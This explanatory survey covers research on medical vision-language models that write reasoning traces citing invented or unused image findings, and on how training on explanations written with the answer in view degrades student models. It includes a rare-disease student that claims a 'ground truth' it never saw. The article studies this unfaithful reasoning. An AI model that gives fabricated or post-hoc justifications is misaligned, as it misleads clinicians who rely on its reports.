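# Hallucinated visual evidence in medical vision-language models, and the part played by explanations written from known answers

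## How medical image models learn to explain their answers

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image and some text and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether there is fluid around the lungs. Researchers call this task visual question answering, and they often make the questions multiple-choice so that a program can grade the answers. Before answering, many of these models write out steps that describe what the image shows and what that suggests. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

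Clinicians can check a model's reasoning trace against the scan, but the trace often names findings that are not in the scan or that did not influence the answer. One suspected cause is the example explanations that models learn from. In many cases, another model wrote these examples with the correct diagnosis already in its prompt.

### From pixels to words

Google Research and Google DeepMind introduced MedGemma, a family of openly available medical models, in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The version that accepts images joins an image encoder called MedSigLIP to a language model from Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 series. The encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes Gemma 3, the encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a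 list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the lists of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 lists. A matrix multiplication then converts each list to the length that the language model uses for words.

The results are visual tokens. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and visual tokens are part of the same sequence. Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a hairline fracture or a small nodule may occupy only a fraction of one.

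Three-dimensional scans need a further step because the encoder accepts only two-dimensional images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the current version takes in a CT or MRI study as a series of up to 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens. Longer studies are sampled at equal intervals, so a lesion that lies wholly on a skipped slice is missing from the model's input.

The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. Write I for the image, Q for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply Y. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

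P(Y | I, Q) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × P(y₃ | I, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

The model generates each token from the image, the question and the text it has already written. If it writes that there is fluid at the left base, that statement influences the rest of the reply, along with the visual tokens. The architecture has no separate channel for observations, so a description based on the image takes the same form as one the model wrote only because such descriptions tend to follow similar questions.

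### What training on traces does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs word by word. Each example consists of an image, a question and a target text, here a trace followed by the answer. At every position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next in the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = − Σ log P(y*ₜ | I, Q, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁),

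where the star marks the target's own tokens. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, used this formula to train medical models on brain scans. A target token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

No term in the formula measures whether a sentence is true of the image. If the target trace mentions a nodule, the model reduces its loss by making the word "nodule" more probable at that point. When the nodule is visible, the image helps to predict the word, and training can strengthen the link between them. But the model can also reduce its loss when no nodule is visible, by learning which findings usually accompany such questions. The quality of the traces therefore matters a good deal, and good traces are hard to obtain.

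### Why developers work backwards from the answer

Medical archives contain many images paired with a conclusion. The data Google added for MedGemma 1.5 include 605,732 training examples of chest X-rays with free-text reports from a hospital system in India, and 335,825 pathology slides with the text of the final diagnosis. Such records rarely include the steps that led from the image to the conclusion.

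Having experts write the steps is slow. For S-Chain, three doctors chose slices from brain MRI scans, drew boxes around the relevant regions, described and graded what they saw, and linked it to a stage of dementia. The 12,000 images took about 2,100 hours of expert labour, or roughly ten minutes each. At that rate, annotating the Indian X-rays alone would take more than 100,000 hours.

The cheaper course is to give a capable model the question together with the known answer and ask it to fill in the reasoning. The model that writes the traces is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the practice for text, where question-answer pairs are likewise plentiful and derivations scarce. With an image added to their notation, and with R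 for the trace and A for the correct answer, the teacher samples from

P(R | I, Q, A),

while the student, once in use, must produce its trace from

P(R | I, Q).

A trace is answer-conditioned if the model or person writing it has seen the answer, as the teacher has, and answer-blind if they have not. Peng and colleagues call the difference between the distributions of these two kinds of trace a train-inference mismatch, where inference means using a model after training.

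Bayes' rule gives an idea of what the extra A does. For an idealised teacher whose probabilities are consistent with one another,

P(R | I, Q, A) = P(R | I, Q) × P(A | I, Q, R) / P(A | I, Q).

Giving the teacher model the answer multiplies the probability of each reasoning trace by a factor proportional to how likely that trace is to lead to the answer. If the teacher would reach the correct diagnosis one time in twenty on its own, a trace that makes the diagnosis certain becomes twenty times as likely. The image affects the result only through the teacher's own reading of it, which in this example mostly pointed to other diagnoses. But the correct diagnosis is also true information about the patient, and it may direct the teacher to a real finding that it would have missed. The formula does not show which effect is larger. Researchers have measured the harm to student models on mathematics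 problems, and Le-Duc and colleagues found that medical models trained on traces from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had the true answer in its prompt, often inherited its hallucinations.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The practice goes back to work on text in which one model was both teacher and student. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and a large set of questions with answers but no explanations. They showed the model a handful of worked examples and had it write a rationale, their word for a trace, and an answer for each question. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

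This loop stalls because a question the model always gets wrong never yields a training example. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization to address this. For each failed question, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a new rationale. They removed the hint before training, so the example read "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint." In their notation, the step replaces p(r | x) with p(r | x, y), which they thought might be a better space to search for rationales.

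On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop and 72.5% with rationalization added. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached 10.1% with the loop and 10.7% with rationalization added. This difference is very small, and the higher score came after ten more rounds of training. Rationalization supplied examples for only 0.5% of the mathematics questions, compared with 8.5% of the commonsense ones.

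The hint helped on at least one task, and these results are a fair part of why the idea spread. But they measure only the accuracy of answers. Rationales were kept whenever the final answer was correct, and a guess among five options is correct a fifth of the time. This filter is even weaker when the prompt contains the answer, because the model can just repeat it. Zelikman and colleagues collected rationales that reached the right option by poor arguments, such as stating that the answer must have a certain property and then that the chosen option has it. They warned that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. Their warning applies to medical images because questions about them are very often yes-or-no.

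### Explanations written without the image

A year later, *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how readily a model invents visual evidence when it has none. The researchers used ScienceQA, a collection of about 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions, some with images. They first fine-tuned a small language model on the text alone. It answered 81.63% of questions correctly when it gave the answer directly, and 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first.

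To find out why, they split the task between two models, one to write the rationale and one to answer using it. Accuracy was 78.57%, still lower than when answering directly. They then read 50 of the errors and found that a hallucinated rationale had led to the wrong answer in 28 of them (56%). One question asked whether two magnets in a picture would attract or repel. The model, which had no access to the picture, wrote that the south pole of one magnet was closest to the south pole of the other and concluded that they would repel, but the picture showed a north pole facing a south pole.

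Adding a written caption of the image raised accuracy only to 79.37%. Adding features from an image encoder raised it to 85.31% and corrected 17 of the 28 hallucination errors (60.7%). The remaining errors mostly involved reading maps.

Zhang and colleagues trained on rationales written by people, not by a teacher model working backwards from the answer. Model-written explanations of known answers therefore cannot be the only source of hallucinated visual evidence. Training text that describes things the student model cannot see is enough to cause it. Word overlap with the human rationales is also a poor measure of the problem. The text-only model's rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 for overlap, because a rationale about the wrong pole differs from the correct one in only a few words.

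### Invented findings and unused findings

"Hallucinated visual evidence" covers two faults. One is an invented finding, where the trace includes something that is absent from the image. For example, a model asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia might answer yes and cite consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) in the right lower lobe when that lobe is clear.

The second fault can occur even when everything in the trace is true, so a radiologist who compared the trace with the X-ray would not detect it. LLaVA-Med, another open medical model, justified one answer with the words "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image." If the heart on such an X-ray really is enlarged, but the model would have given the same answer for a heart of normal size, perhaps because the wording of the question suggested that answer, then the enlarged heart is an unused finding.

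The right way to test whether a model invented a finding is to compare the finding with the image, using a radiologist, an expert's annotations or a second model. This comparison can't show whether the model used the finding to reach its answer, because it doesn't examine the model's behaviour. Testing that requires changing the finding and checking whether the answer changes too.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, edited X-rays to test whether models' correct answers depended on the relevant part of the image. They asked six models whether there was evidence of a given finding in X-rays on which experts had marked that finding with a box. When a model answered correctly, an image editor removed the finding from inside the box, which should have reversed the answer. Edits outside the box should not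 have changed it. MedGemma 1.5, reasoning step by step, answered 1,405 questions from the ImaGenome dataset. Of its answers, 39.36% were incorrect, 20.28% were correct and passed every check, and 40.36% were correct but failed at least one. About two thirds of its correct answers were therefore not shown to depend on the region that experts had marked.

That share probably overestimates the problem somewhat, because some findings, such as the size of the heart relative to the chest, depend on the whole image, and a local edit handles them badly. But "yes" was the correct answer to every question, so a model inclined to say yes could score well while making little use of the evidence. The test also targets a region of the image, regardless of what the trace mentions. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* describes a test matched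 more closely to the explanation, developed for vision-language models in general. A program extracts the visual claims from a model's own explanation and edits the image to test them.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning trace. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the presence of a mass or the side it was on, while keeping the image the same, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they inserted the altered text as though the model had just written it, the answer followed in 73.5% of eligible yes-or-no and forced-choice cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for an earlier version of MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%, so whether a model appears to use its reasoning can depend heavily on how the test presents the altered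 text. Changing the side had much less effect than most other changes. Even when the altered text was inserted as the model's own, LLaVA-Med's answer followed a switch between left and right only 17.2% of the time.

The two faults can vary separately. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) planted cues in chest X-ray questions and scored the explanations separately for clinical fidelity and causal attribution, meaning whether the explanation acknowledges what influenced the answer. Proprietary models scored only slightly higher than open ones on fidelity (36.1% against 31.7%) but much higher on attribution (25.0% against 1.4%).

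A model can pass a test of whether its answers depend on written evidence even when that evidence is invented. Bhowal and colleagues also supplied the altered text after replacing the X-ray or scan with a plain grey picture, which could not support any finding. The altered text changed both models' answers more often than it had with the real image, in 38.7% of cases instead of 36.3% for LLaVA-Med and 68.3% instead of 55.9% for MedGemma.

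## Mathematics: the same problems explained with and without the answer in view

Mathematics is a good place to test whether answer-conditioned traces damage a student model, because a program can check every final answer and there is no image to misread. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model explain the same problems with and without the answer in its prompt, then trained one copy of that model on each set of explanations.

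### One model, two sets of explanations

Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, served as both teacher and student. One prompt gave it only the problem and asked it to derive the answer, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues sampled two traces per problem under each prompt and kept the first whose final answer a program confirmed as correct. Both prompts yielded a correct trace for 935 problems, and these problems made up the two training sets.

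The researchers fine-tuned one student on the answer-blind traces and one on the answer-conditioned traces, with identical settings, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Neither student saw any answers when tested. The penalty for answer-conditioning is the difference in accuracy between them:

Δ = accuracy(answer-blind student) − accuracy(answer-conditioned student).

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answer-blind student scored 95.1% and the answer-conditioned student 78.9%. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% before this training, so the answer-blind traces barely changed its score, and nearly all of the 16.2-point gap arose because the answer-conditioned traces lowered it.

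| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, all problems | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 89.8 | 70.9 | 18.9 |
| Minerva (university science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad qualifying exams) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

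The penalty mostly grows with difficulty. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points, but the gap was at least 26.7 points with every seed.

The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so a student trained on them might do worse simply because they contain less reasoning. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student on the shortened traces. It scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the loss.

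On problems where both students finished with an answer, the answer-conditioned student was 9.5 points less accurate than the answer-blind student. It also gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Although it had trained on shorter traces, it wrote longer ones in the test, about 17,900 characters compared with the answer-blind student's 13,900. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the student having learned to write towards a known answer, so that when it had none, it kept writing without settling on one.

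The penalty varies by model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, each learning from its own traces, the penalties ranged from 1.2 points for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 29.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Traces from other teachers also harmed Qwen3-8B, by 14.8 points with a Nemotron model from NVIDIA as the teacher and by 10.2 points with GLM-Z1-9B.

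In practice, developers often show the teacher the answer only for problems it failed, as in STaR. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding traces for those problems to the answer-blind ones, so that 45.8% of the training set was answer-conditioned. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the added traces gave it new problems to learn from.

### Stating the answer early

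Lee and colleagues found that the two sets of traces differ in where the correct answer first appears. They measured the answer-first rate, which is the share of traces that mention the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. This rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones.

A model that states the answer early isn't always working backwards. On an easy problem, it may reach the answer quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking it, which is presumably why the early-answer rate is well above zero even in answer-blind traces. To separate the effect of stating the answer early from the effect of the problems where this tends to happen, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or not at all. They trained one student on each group, and two more on the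 answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems.

With one seed, the early-answer traces produced a student that scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the late-answer traces one that scored 86.2%. The answer-blind traces for the same problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%. The difference between the groups, after subtracting whatever the choice of problems contributed, is

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points,

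and the average over three seeds was 16.9. Early-answer traces therefore did most of the harm, although the late-answer traces still cost 8.6 points relative to their answer-blind counterparts.

Lee and colleagues then deleted the line in each early-answer trace where the answer first appeared, and trained again. The deletion removed about 1.4% of a typical trace and raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that stating the answer early causes much of the harm, since nearly everything else in those traces stayed the same.

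The answer-conditioned student also learned to state its answer early. In its solutions to MATH-500 problems, it gave the answer in the first fifth of the text 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Part of this gap arises because its solutions were longer, so the first fifth had more room for the answer to appear. When the cut-off is a fixed number of characters and only problems that both students solved are counted, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

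Across the eight models, the rise in the answer-first rate when the teacher saw the answer correlated closely with the later penalty (r = 0.96). A developer could therefore screen a teacher by generating a few hundred traces before training any student. Eight models is a small sample, but a fit to six of them predicted a penalty of 17.4 points for the Nemotron model before that model was trained, and the observed penalty was 17.6.

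### What the teacher sees and what it is told to do

The answer-conditioned prompt contained both the answer and a request to reason towards it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed the request. When they told the teacher to derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points. The answer-first rate of the traces fell to 36.0%. Two more neutral prompts, which they call "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave 93.7% and 94.3%. They conclude that the request causes most of the drop and that seeing the answer alone lowers the score by about a point.

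That conclusion holds when the teacher sees only a short final answer, but it may not hold when the teacher sees more. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model a complete worked solution and asked it only to solve the original question correctly. They fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces written this way, and separately on 800 correct traces written without help. After training on the unaided traces, it scored 90.9% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on AIME 2024, close to its original scores. After training on the guided traces, it scored 65.5% and 20.2%. The loss on MATH-500 was larger than the one Lee and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, even though Kim, Luo and colleagues had not asked for a rationalization.

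Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of uncertainty. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" 182.5 times per trace without the solution and 8.8 times with the full solution in view. When they showed it only the solution's short write-up, without the exploratory thinking, the count rose to 159.8. These words often mark the point where a model reconsiders a step and tries another, so a student model trained without such examples may not learn to recover from mistakes.

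The guided traces in the training experiment were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones. Kim and colleagues did not match the lengths, so the effect could come from the loss of doubt, the loss of length, or both. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives further evidence that the loss of doubt may matter. It describes fine-tuning five models on 800 of their own traces with the uncertain wording suppressed. Although every trace had a correct answer, all five models got worse on AIME 2024, and the largest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

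### Why a correctness filter misses the damage

Every trace in both of Lee and colleagues' training sets ended in the correct answer, so a correctness filter could not have distinguished the sets. The harmful traces differed from the harmless ones in how they reached the answer, which such a filter does not check. When a model writes a trace without seeing the answer, a correct result is some evidence that the reasoning works, because the model had to find the answer somehow. It is much weaker evidence when the model was given the answer, as with STaR's hints.

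A stricter check on the final output doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming tasks, where the teacher saw a reference solution and a trace counted as correct only if its code passed all the tests. The answer-conditioned student solved 58.8% of the MBPP+ benchmark problems, while the answer-blind student solved 68.3%.

### Multiple-choice questions, and what they suggest for medicine

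The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests. On a 2,000-question sample of MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the answer-blind student scored 54.8% and the answer-conditioned student 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the scores were 37.6% and 40.2%. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the test format, in which a model selects an option and needs little derivation.

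This exception matters for medical image models because researchers often test them with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But both students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread from mathematics to multiple-choice questions. Training on answer-conditioned explanations of multiple-choice questions could still be harmful. The test also measured only which option the student picked. If a short answer requires little reasoning, the reasoning can get worse without changing the score.

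Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in medicine, though with text alone, in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of medical licensing questions written by a much larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when the model answered each question once, and from 74.7% to 84.1% when it answered 64 times and the most common answer counted. The share of reasoning steps that a model judge flagged as containing a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts, who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, each found a rise of about 13 percentage points.

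Here too, selecting for correct answers did not help. On 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

Of the 20,356 traces in this training data, 870 (4.3%) were answer-conditioned. The teacher first tried each question without the answer, and it saw the correct option only when it had not produced enough correct explanations. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without the answer-conditioned traces, the rise in errors, averaged by question, fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. These traces therefore accounted for about a quarter of the harm, and the rest arose from answer-blind traces. However, the answer-conditioned traces also came from the questions that the teacher found hardest, and its explanations of hard questions may be worse for other reasons.

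The mechanism also seems to differ from the one in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues had each model choose an option before writing any reasoning, and measured the probability it gave to the answer it would eventually reach. Training lowered this probability from 0.75 to 0.64, so the student was committing to its answer later. Its explanations contained more false medical claims even though it did not show the early commitment that Lee and colleagues found. A medical developer who checked only the answer-first rate could miss the increase in false claims.

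### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The answer-first rate works when the answer is a number that a program can search for. Peng and colleagues propose three measures, all of which they call anchoring, for open-ended requests, where the answer A is a written reply, often several paragraphs long. As before, Q is the question and R is the trace.

Lexical anchoring measures how many of the reply's distinctive words turn up in the trace. It considers only content words in the reply that are absent from the question, and gives rare words more weight:

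A_lex = Σ idf(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × n_A(w).

Here n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times word w occurs in the trace and in the reply, and idf(w) is larger for words that few replies contain. The score ranges from 0 for a trace that uses none of these words to 1 for a trace that repeats all of them as often as the reply does.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the reply guides the writing of the trace from one token to the next. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. Peng and colleagues compute the entropy with and without the reply in the prompt and average the difference over the T tokens of the trace:

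A_traj = (1/T) × Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)].

A trace of three tokens shows how trajectory anchoring is calculated. At the first token, the model has four equally likely continuations without the reply (2 bits of uncertainty) and two with it (1 bit), so the difference is 1. The second token depends on grammar, so the uncertainty is 1 bit with or without the reply and the difference is 0. At the third token, there are eight equally likely continuations without the reply (3 bits) and only one with it (0 bits), so the difference is 3. Trajectory anchoring is the average of these differences, (1 + 0 + 3) / 3, or about 1.33 bits per token. The student has to write the same trace without the reply, so at the third token it has eight equally likely continuations where the teacher had one. Calculating the difference at every token takes a lot of computation for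 long traces, so Peng and colleagues sampled five positions in each.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the opposite direction and measures how much the trace reveals about the reply. Let ℓ(A | …) be the average log₂ probability per token that a model assigns to the reply. Then

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. If the reply costs 4 bits per token given the question alone and 3 bits once the model has read the trace, the score is (−3 + 4) / 4 = 0.25. A high score is harder to interpret than high trajectory anchoring, because sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict.

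### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to forbid the teacher to reveal the answer in its explanation. Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt, which asks for an explanation leading to the reply, with one that adds this prohibition and a harsher one that threatens punishment by an "Almighty Ruler". A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote traces under each prompt, and the researchers scored 5,000 traces per method. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and traces written without seeing the answer set the low end of the scale.

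| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical anchoring | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the reply | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibition slightly reduced the number of shared words but raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to a psychological effect in which people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They hypothesize that a model has to keep track of the reply's contents to avoid revealing them, so the reply keeps influencing each word. One prediction of this hypothesis is that the model attends more to the reply when writing under the prohibition, but they have not yet tested that.

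The evidence for the rise is modest. When the measurement was repeated with Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 under the prohibition and to 50.4 with threats. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, based on how uneven the entropy is along a trace, which also seemed to show that hiding the answer backfired. That effect largely vanished after recalibration, and the measure was dropped. It is safer to conclude that the prohibition made the traces look slightly less dependent on the answer without making them so.

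Training students on the traces gave mixed results. Peng and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model explain replies to 100,000 requests and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the explanations. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, the student scored 50.8 with neutral traces, 51.5 with the prohibition and 52.8 with threats. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to its instructions over a long conversation, its score fell from 38.2 with neutral traces to 35.5 with the prohibition and 33.0 with threats.

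### Planning before explaining

Peng and colleagues' alternative, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, gives the teacher a procedure to follow rather than something to avoid. The teacher still sees the reply throughout, but it writes in two stages. It first writes a skeleton, which is a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short note on what the step does, without its result. For example, a note may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then follows the skeleton to write the full trace.

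A plan this coarse should carry little information about the reply. A choice among eight tags conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-step skeleton convey at most 30 bits, plus any information in the notes and the number of steps. This limit applies only to the skeleton. The reply is still in the prompt during the second stage, so the teacher could copy it into the trace. Whether the method reduces anchoring therefore has to be measured, and all three scores did fall.

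Students trained on skeleton-guided traces also did better. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 56.3 on ArenaHard and 39.4 on MultiChallenge. When Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher to write skeletons reliably, the scores rose to 59.5 and 41.2.

None of this fully restored performance in mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems before training, 33.3% after training on neutral traces, and 44.2% after training with the fine-tuned skeleton teacher. Some of the loss is probably due to the lack of competition mathematics in the training requests, but we can't tell how much without an answer-blind student for comparison.

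Peng and colleagues did include answer-blind traces in a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 requests. Answer-blind traces gave a score of 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher wrote three and chose the best. Neutral answer-conditioned traces gave 44.0, skeleton-guided ones 48.2, and those from the fine-tuned skeleton teacher 55.1. Showing the teacher the reply therefore lowered the score on open-ended requests by about one point, and a better method of writing the traces raised it by more than that. The drop in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment was more than ten times as large.

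### "Derive first" and "do not reveal"

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by telling the teacher to derive the solution first and give the answer at the end. Peng and colleagues found that a similar-sounding prohibition failed. They summarize it as reasoning step by step without revealing the answer until the end, but the actual prompts differ more than these summaries do.

Peng and colleagues prompt the model to give the solution first, then an explanation that must not state or hint at anything in the solution. The explanation can therefore never reach the answer, whereas a derive-first trace ends with it. Their prompt also omits the neutral version's requests for reasoning "from the question to your solutions" and for logical connections between steps. These omissions could account for some of the effect that Peng and colleagues attribute to hiding the answer.

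The answers also differ in length. A teacher model can easily withhold a number until the last line, but it can hardly explain a reply of several paragraphs without hinting at its contents, so the ban on hints leaves it little to write that is both relevant and allowed.

The two groups also judged success differently. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on problems with a single correct answer. Peng and colleagues based their case against the prohibition on trajectory anchoring and long conversations, and for Qwen3-8B the prohibition slightly improved results on the other three of their four main benchmarks. Neither group used the other's measure, so it is unknown whether a derive-first instruction lowers trajectory anchoring. The results are compatible if the benefit comes from telling the teacher which work to do, as both the derive-first prompt and the skeleton do. Even so, the derive-first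 prompt left a penalty of 4.3 points, and teachers do not always follow such instructions. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) told a medical teacher to save the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning and still found phrases like "ground truth is X" in the traces.

Methods that show the teacher the answer can also work. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that come with passages containing the evidence. The teacher was given the correct answer only when the student's attempt had failed, and it had to correct that attempt against the passages. Li and colleagues then kept the candidate trace that made the correct answer most probable for an untrained copy of the student. Qwen3-8B trained this way answered 58.4% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the training questions,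 and 68.6% on a related one, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Training on answers alone gave 56.2% and 47.9%, and training on the student's own correct traces gave 42.6% and 52.1%.

A STaR-style method also beat the student's own correct traces, with 51.0% and 61.3%, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found in mathematics. These comparisons involve whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of showing the answer. Li and colleagues' selection rule favours traces that make the answer easy to predict, which is a warning sign under probabilistic anchoring. But their rewriting model was given the evidence as text and could compare each claim with a sentence in the passages, whereas a teacher explaining a scan can compare its claims only with its own reading of the image.

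## Rare diseases: a student model that cites a "ground truth" it was never given

Singh and colleagues gave a teacher model written descriptions of patients with rare diseases, along with each patient's diagnosis, and trained a smaller student model on the teacher's explanations. The student then diagnosed new patients with no diagnosis in its prompt. In about a third of its replies, it wrote a phrase of the form "ground truth is X", using the researchers' term for the known correct answer. X was the student's own guess, and it was usually wrong.

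The cases came from ZebraMap, a collection of rare-disease case reports. It also holds images, but Singh and colleagues used only the text, so their results concern written case descriptions, not scans.

### How the phrase reaches the student

The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher wrote 18,388 traces covering 1,090 diseases. The test set had 2,000 cases, eight for each of 250 diseases.

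One of the training cases concerns nemaline myopathy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. The teacher's prompt contained both the case description and the name of the disease, and the teacher's trace referred to that name as the ground truth. The student's training example paired this trace with the case description alone.

Fine-tuning on this example trains the student to give a high probability to "nemaline" where the trace names the disease. The teacher could copy the word from its prompt, but the student has to infer it from the description, which is hard for a small model and a rare disease. The words "ground truth is" are much easier to learn because they are the same for every disease. The student can therefore learn to announce a ground truth without learning to name the right disease.

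Suppose the trained student is given a case of some other muscle disease and writes that the ground truth is nemaline myopathy. It then generates the rest of the reply from text that includes this diagnosis. In the training traces, the diagnosis that followed the phrase "ground truth" was always correct, so the student has seen no examples in which such a diagnosis is rejected.

### From the phrase to the wrong diagnosis

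Of the 2,000 test replies, 678 (33.9%) contained the phrase. Of these, 604 (89.1%) used it with the wrong disease, and in 450 of those 604 (74.5%) the student also gave that disease as its final diagnosis. Those 450 replies were 22.5% of the total.

The student was correct in 20.5% of cases when it didn't use the phrase and 10.8% when it did. The 10.8% combines two very different groups. The table divides the cases by what the student wrote and gives the percentage that each model diagnosed correctly. The filtered student is a second copy, trained after Singh and colleagues deleted the phrase from the traces. The teacher took this test without seeing the diagnoses.

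| What the unfiltered student wrote | Cases | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 17.9 |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 29.7 |
| Phrase with the wrong disease | 604 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Singh and colleagues describe the drop from 20.5% to 2.6% as an 18-point collapse. Much of the drop reflects the difficulty of the cases, since the other two models also did about half as well on the 604 cases as on the 1,322. The unfiltered student was 8 points behind the filtered one on those 604 cases, but this comparison is biased against the unfiltered student because the group includes only cases where it named the wrong disease. The same kind of selection favors it on the 74 cases where it named the right one. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against reading the differences within these groups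 as causal.

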